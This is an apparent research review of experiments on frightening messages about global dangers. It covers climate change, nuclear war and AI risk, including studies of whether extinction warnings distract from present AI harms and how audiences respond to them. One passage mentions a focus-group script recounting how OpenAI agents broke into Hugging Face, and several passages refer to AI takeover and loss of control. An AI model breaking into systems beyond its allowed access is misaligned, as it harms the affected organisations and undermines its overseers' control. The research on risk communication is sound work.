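Results from health experiments apply only partly to messages about asteroids, nuclear war or AI. A smoker who quits improves her own chances whatever other smokers do. But someone who spends an hour writing to a politician about nuclear weapons ends up no safer than a neighbour who doesn't write.

People who follow a health campaign's advice can usually remove the danger themselves, but with a global danger they depend on others to do it. Someone may be certain that a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid, but also that writing a letter won't affect whether anyone launches it. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed about extinction seem to have thought this way, since they rated governments as far more able to make a difference than ordinary citizens. To work on them, a warning would need to raise collective efficacy, the belief that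 people can succeed by acting together.

The results probably apply best to one-off actions such as voting or signing a petition, where a campaigner can point to earlier successes, and least well to supervolcanoes. Climate change, the global danger on which researchers have run the biggest experiments, falls somewhere in between.

### A doom message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of getting people to act on climate change, chosen from proposals by researchers around the world. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a frightening message in a style the team calls "doom and gloom". It said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that people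 who worried about polar bears were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

Afterwards, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies. They also said whether they would use social media to share a tip about eating less meat. Finally, they could have up to eight trees planted, one for each page they finished of the number-spotting task that Gradidge and colleagues also used.

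| Outcome | Largest gain over the control group | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 2.3 points out of 100 | Describing local disasters and how they affect one's own life |
| Support for policies | 2.6 points out of 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult |
| Willingness to share the tip | 12.1 percentage points | The doom message |
| Trees planted | None | Nothing |

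The 12.1-point gain in sharing isn't directly comparable with the smaller gains, because the scales differ. Sharing was a yes-or-no question, so a slight change of opinion could turn a no into a yes, while the same change might move a rating by only a point or two. The question also measured stated support rather than action. And people may share alarming news for different reasons. Under the model, sharing it to warn friends would be controlling the danger, while sharing it to feel less alone with one's fear would be controlling fear.

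Tree planting was the only action that took much effort, and the doom message reduced it. The team considers it possible that frightened people gave up because a few trees seemed pointless. But writing the letter to a child also reduced tree planting, and so did a friendly message inviting people to work together. The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to get through, so people may have run out of patience before they reached the tree-planting task.

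Some of the reductions remained when the team adjusted for the time people had spent on each message. Five messages, not including the doom message, now appeared to increase tree planting. The adjustment is rough, because slow readers may differ from fast ones in other ways. Tree planting also had more room to fall than to rise, since 53% of the control group finished all eight pages. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that fear replaces action.

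The clearest sign of a backfire was that the doom message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate (below about 65 out of 100). But it made even many sceptics more willing to share the tip. Most participants already believed in climate change (the average belief score was about 86), so the overall figures mainly reflect how a warning affects believers.

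In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the American results. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

### When a dire message makes people doubt the danger

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer suggested why a frightening message might make people deny a danger. Many people like to believe that the world is just and that people mostly get what they deserve. A warning that climate change will ruin the lives of innocent children contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the warning is wrong.

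In one experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with ways technology might solve the problem. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences and then watched a video in which global warming threatened children. Those given sentences about a just world were more sceptical about global warming afterwards than the rest, and less willing to reduce their own emissions. With about 22 people in each group, an effect would reach statistical significance only if it were roughly twice the average for fear appeals. Experiments this small tend to overestimate the effects they find. Both experiments also measured only what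 people said.

The nearest thing to a large replication is the 63-country experiment, although it wasn't designed as one. (Willer was one of its more than two hundred co-authors.) None of the 11 messages, including the doom message, reduced average belief in climate change. This makes it unlikely that dire warnings generally produce disbelief, but it doesn't settle whether they do among people who believe strongly in a just world, because nobody measured that belief. The fall in policy support among sceptics is a separate result, since a person can accept that the climate is changing and still resent a message that seems designed to scare him into paying more tax.

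### What got people to write letters and give money

Planting trees does little about the causes of climate change, so later researchers tested actions aimed at governments and companies. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or a control group. Participants could promise, for example, to join a march or to move their savings out of banks that fund fossil fuels. They could also donate real money or write a letter that the team delivered to their representative.

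| What people could do | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Raise public awareness (marches, newsletters, conversations) | Climate campaigns succeed, and taking part feels good | 10 points out of 100 |
| Influence politics (petitions, letters, supporting candidates) | The same | 6 points |
| Use their money (donations, changing banks) | America's natural places are pure and sacred, and warming is spoiling them | 6 points |
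| Change how they live (less beef, fewer flights) | Climate change costs households more than they think, and action helps | 6 points |

The message about successful campaigns did best overall, though the differences between the best messages and the runners-up were often too small to be sure of. It told people about the Sunrise Movement, an American campaign that had helped advance climate legislation, and said that acting could make them happier and bring them closer to others. Follow-up experiments suggested that its effect came mostly from efficacy, but that efficacy and pleasant feelings worked better together than either did alone.

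A message that combined threat with efficacy did less well. It warned of hurricanes, drought and rising seas, said the poor would suffer most, and asked whether action would make the world fairer. Goldwert and colleagues see this as evidence for pairing efficacy with positive emotions. But the two messages also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fear.

Some of the most successful messages did contain a threat. The one about sacred places said that Americans had to act "before it is too late", and the one about household costs focused on what climate change would do to people's budgets. Another, which presented climate change as a danger to the American way of life, was the most effective at getting people to write to their representatives. It raised the odds by 27%, which would take the share who wrote from 41% in the control group to about 47%. These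 threats all concerned something close to home that people might want to protect, and none of the messages told people that humanity was finished.

People in the experiment were also much more willing to promise action than to take it. In the control group, 65% said they would attend a climate march, but only 19% reported signing a petition, which takes less than a minute. The message about successful campaigns had the largest effect on the overall political measure, which included promises, but it didn't have the largest effect on letter writing. The message about sacred places increased donations the most, by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

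Convincing people that an action works may not be enough to make them take it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested another 17 approaches on 7,624 Americans. Some taught people how much difference various actions make, for example through a quiz. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025), these lessons convinced people that the actions were effective but did not inspire them to act. The study measured intentions, so the lessons failed to increase even stated support. Asking people why climate news mattered to them or to someone they knew did more to get them to share news and petitions.

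In another American experiment, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) taught people which lifestyle changes matter most (*Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*). Many had overrated recycling and underrated avoiding long flights, and the lessons made them commit to more effective changes. Perhaps a threat or a personal connection makes people want to act, and knowing what works mainly redirects those who already want to.

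### How people feel a week later

None of these large experiments shows whether a frightening message makes people anxious for long. Vlasceanu and colleagues asked people who read the doom message how scared, helpless or hopeful they felt only immediately before and after reading it. The control group didn't answer these questions at the same points, and the researchers didn't follow up with anyone later. A reader who soon forgot the message could have given the same answers as one who slept badly for two weeks.

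Research on vaccines has the same gap. All 54 studies that Limbu and Huhmann reviewed were cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured the results only once. The researchers also rarely checked whether anyone got vaccinated. Goldwert and colleagues did contact their participants again after two weeks to see whether the effects on advocacy had lasted, but only a quarter replied, which was too few to tell.

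A few researchers have followed behaviour for longer, though not after frightening messages. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, participants recorded every day what they did about climate change. Those who received moral arguments for action recorded civic and political actions, which included talking to friends, at a rate 34% higher than the control group. The absolute difference was small, as they took such actions on about 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group.

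Effects can also fade. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) gave 31 students in the Netherlands a six-week course meant to encourage climate action. The students' collective action increased, then fell back within three months. If the effects of a six-week course can wear off that quickly, those of a single frightening article may well do so too. But fear could last longer than the urge to act, which would matter to anyone who thinks scientists' warnings are making people ill.

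### The night of *The Day After*

*The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, gave researchers their best early chance to study a frightening message outside the laboratory. About 100 million Americans watched it. In the film, nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City, and survivors in the nearby town of Lawrence slowly die of radiation sickness. A teachers' group, Educators for Social Responsibility, had advised parents not to let children under 12 watch it. ABC set up telephone lines with counsellors for distressed viewers.

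William Adams and colleagues polled Americans shortly before and shortly after the broadcast, and found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear weapons policy. When they published the results in 1986, they called them "unexpected" in the title. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also compared people's views before and after, found that the film did more to make nuclear war salient than to change what people wanted the government to do. Other researchers thought this picture was too simple. That same year, French and Van Hoorn published a reassessment under the title *Half a Nation Saw Nuclear War and Nobody Blinked?*

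These studies are better evidence about stated support than about anxiety or action, and even there they have serious weaknesses. People chose whether to watch the film, so viewers may already have differed from non-viewers. The public had learned what the film was about from weeks of publicity, so polls taken before the broadcast are a poor baseline. Straight after the film, ABC showed a live debate in which Carl Sagan argued against the arms race and the conservative writer William F. Buckley defended deterrence. Within three days, West Germany's parliament had approved the arrival of new American missiles and Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Any poll taken later that week measured the combined effect of the film, the publicity, the debate and these events.

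The extended parallel process model offers one explanation for the small change in opinion. The film presented an overwhelming threat and ended with a written hope that nations would find a way to avert it, but it didn't tell viewers how they could help. A simpler explanation is that viewers could be equally horrified and still disagree about the remedy. Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. A campaigner for disarmament could have felt just as depressed and decided that the deterrent was the problem.

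## Experiments with warnings about AI

Pinker worries that adding an AI takeover to the list of dangers makes other dangers seem less urgent. Some critics within AI research argue more narrowly that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this narrower claim in 2024.

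### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people from the Prolific website. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five headlines about existential risk, another five about immediate risks, and a third five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

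Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If warnings of extinction are a distraction, people who read them should rate the immediate risks lower than the control group does. These are the differences for the group that read about existential risk:

| Rating of immediate risks | First test | Repeat in June |
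|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, a rise, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The same headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points out of 5 in February and 0.25 in June. If anything, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about AI in general, so the results look more like concern spreading than concern running out.

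The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It could be a contrast effect, since someone who has just read that AI might kill everybody may find a biased hiring program less serious by comparison without caring any less about it. The larger June experiment did not repeat the fall. Its reported p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. The experiments differed in that half the May participants were British and each person in May rated only one harm of each kind.

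In every group, people rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. A picture caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarizes this as "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". But the three ratings measured risk perception, not fear, and a person can think job losses are more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction. The impact ratings are harder to interpret. Existential risks, immediate risks and even benefits all scored about the same, so respondents may have given a high number to anything that sounded important.

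### What a few headlines can't show about politics and the press

Participants could rate every danger higher, because raising one rating in a questionnaire did not require lowering another. Institutions have less freedom. An editor has one front page, and a minister with time for a single AI bill must choose whether it will deal with deepfakes or with systems that escape human control, even if the minister cares about both.

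*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that warnings simply distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. It leaves open whether warnings affect funding, regulation and which experts governments listen to. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing for these effects on institutions would mean comparing the numbers of, for example, research grants, parliamentary questions and news articles before and after a major warning, and working out what would have happened without it.

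By February 2024, the famous statement on extinction was nine months old, and many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably seen coverage of it. The experiments compared people who had just read five more headlines with people who hadn't, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes makes the suitably limited claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

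Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how important other social issues were and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. The petition question was closer to a measure of action than the three ratings were, but their article includes results only for the ratings.

### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Johanna Roniger compared ways of warning people about AI in a study of 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. A control group read no article. The others read one of three articles explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version described only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

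The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated existential risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it a 1. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, and it might have raised perceived risk further if they had trusted it more.

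Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, and average support was highest after the hopeful one. But the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so they don't show that hope works better than fear. People who expected regulation to be effective were more likely to want it, as Witte's extended parallel process model would predict, and so were people who felt more fear.

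Roniger also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article increased support for a pause the most. People who felt hopeful tended to support it less, which is reasonable, since someone who has just read that researchers are making AI safer has less reason to want a pause. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or discuss them with someone.

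The study was not peer reviewed. Roniger posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose users are often already worried about AI, and paid for the participants with help from Lightspeed Grants, a fund for work on humanity's long-term future. She calls some of the findings exploratory. She wrote all three articles and acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion. Each appeal had only one article, so readers may have been responding to a particular example or phrase. The link between fear and support for regulation is only a correlation, because she measured people's emotions rather than assigning them. People who already wanted regulation may have found the article more frightening.

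### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

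Warnings about jobs scored highest on average, those about children scored near the top, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The researchers say that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but their detailed results show that it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Young adults were also more likely than Americans in general to name AI as a cause of extinction in YouGov's 2025 poll.

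This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them very compelling, but it can't show whether any message would work. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages must still choose a least compelling one in each of the 15 questions. If she always chooses one about extinction, that theme ranks last in her answers, even though it would have got her signature. Her answers also count the same as those of someone who would never sign, so the ranking could be the same whether everyone or nobody was ready to protest.

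A theme's score also depends heavily on how its messages are worded. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, people chose mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Three messages are too few to represent everything a campaigner could say about extinction.

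A similar problem affects the top of the ranking. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can win every comparison because it is about something people worry about and still not persuade them to contact a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want stronger regulation of AI. They also believe the risk of extinction is real. They plan to win public support by talking about jobs and children, then use that support to pass safety laws that would also guard against catastrophes. They therefore had no obvious motive to make the danger of extinction look silly, but the results do support the strategy they recommend.

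They suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. To explain why *The Day After* succeeded with an equally deadly subject, they say that many viewers in 1983 remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. However, polls at the time found that the film had hardly changed opinions about nuclear weapons policy.

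### A book talk at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might persuade people better than a headline or a slogan. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Harvard's Division of Science, the university library and the Harvard Book Store hosted the event, which lasted about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and questions from the audience.

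*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience surveys taken before and after the event, using the 89 people whose responses could be matched. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

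Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median appears to jump by 20 points because it can only move from one range to the next, and a few people crossing the 60% line were enough to shift it.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard of it:

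| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the rest. They may have been hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments could have made some people realise how little they had known.

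The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same two surveys before and after a talk on another subject. Some people may have given higher answers in the second survey because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who clearly wanted them to. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching answers in the second, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study. He is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI.

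The audience was also not representative of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The results are therefore evidence about people who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title.

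### Doomsday articles and the Hugging Face break-in

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included a similar test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study run between January and May 2026. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change anyone's views, they gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and analysed the responses of the 97 who passed a reading test. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government institute paid for the research.

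After reading the packet, people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence is much stronger for the first change. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the reading changed people's answers than if it did not, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The safety testing figure is also less reliable because people answered different questions before and after reading, and one set may have invited more optimistic answers. The other groups answered the same two sets, so comparing them with the Doomsday readers would have helped, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

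Surprisingly, the researchers could not tell whether the packet had made people more likely to think humans might lose control of AI, a belief central to the takeover scenario. With only 97 participants, the study could have missed a modest change.

Warnings can also have this sort of effect without mentioning extinction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI doing harm. Every story increased its readers' concern about AI.

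*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced this appeal to experts with the story of how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard. The danger now seemed much more plausible to them.

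This fits the idea that people judge a warning partly by who gives it, since they can believe an account of a break-in without trusting the head of an AI company. The evidence is weak because Engagious gives no scores and also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction.

### Why the results can agree

Frightening articles and an hour with Soares made people think the risk was higher, yet existential risk came last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Roniger compared her articles with no article, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with jobs and children. A message about extinction can be more effective than no message but less effective than all the alternatives.

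The experiments also measured different outcomes. Suppose a nurse reads a frightening article and raises her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 10%. She already wanted the government to regulate AI because of what chatbots might do to her children, so her view on regulation stays the same. Roniger would have recorded a change in her perceived risk but not in her policy views. Hoes and Gilardi would have found her as concerned about present harms as before, and Trippenbach and colleagues might have seen her choose the message about children.

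Real respondents show a similar gap between worrying about AI and supporting its regulation. In Engagious' first round, people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Roniger notes that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but were less willing to support regulation. Warnings that raise their perceived risk further may not address their reasons for opposing it.

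Experiments on other subjects also show that feelings about a risk can change without a matching change in views on policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write a story with an AI system about how a distant problem might affect their own lives. In one experiment, 1,007 people took part, and the story involved cuts to science funding that delayed a medical appointment by 14 months. In the other, 894 people took part, and the story involved a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Both risks felt much closer to people who wrote these stories than to people who wrote about something unrelated, by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. But support for policies rose by only 0.10 standard deviations for science funding, which could have been chance, and by 0.67 for satellites. The researchers measured policy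 views differently in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. They had expected a bigger change on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive.

None of the AI studies reports anyone doing anything that took much effort. The Harvard audience agreed with a statement, Roniger's readers said what they intended to do, and Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents chose messages. In the climate experiments, far more people promised to attend a march than signed a petition, so even a large effect on these answers might produce few letters to politicians.

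### Nobody measured anxiety

None of these studies measured anxiety as symptoms or trouble in daily life. Roniger came closest, by asking people which emotions they felt while reading, but their answers can't show whether any fear lasted. Hoes and Gilardi asked about "feelings toward AI" in their May experiment, but that question doesn't measure distress either, and their article doesn't give the results. Engagious writes that many participants were "horrified" by the Hugging Face story, but this is an observer's impression. Kestin and Soares asked the Harvard audience how confident they were in their estimates, but not how they felt about a 70% chance of losing everything.

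*Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, includes survey questions on how far AI makes people feel scared for themselves, worried about society and powerless. A randomised experiment could use these questions and the DASS-21 symptom scale in a follow-up a few weeks after the warning.

About 400 people in each group would usually be enough for such an experiment to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the average effect of fear appeals in health campaigns. If only a quarter of participants replied to the follow-up, as in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,200 people, fewer than the 4,800 Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.
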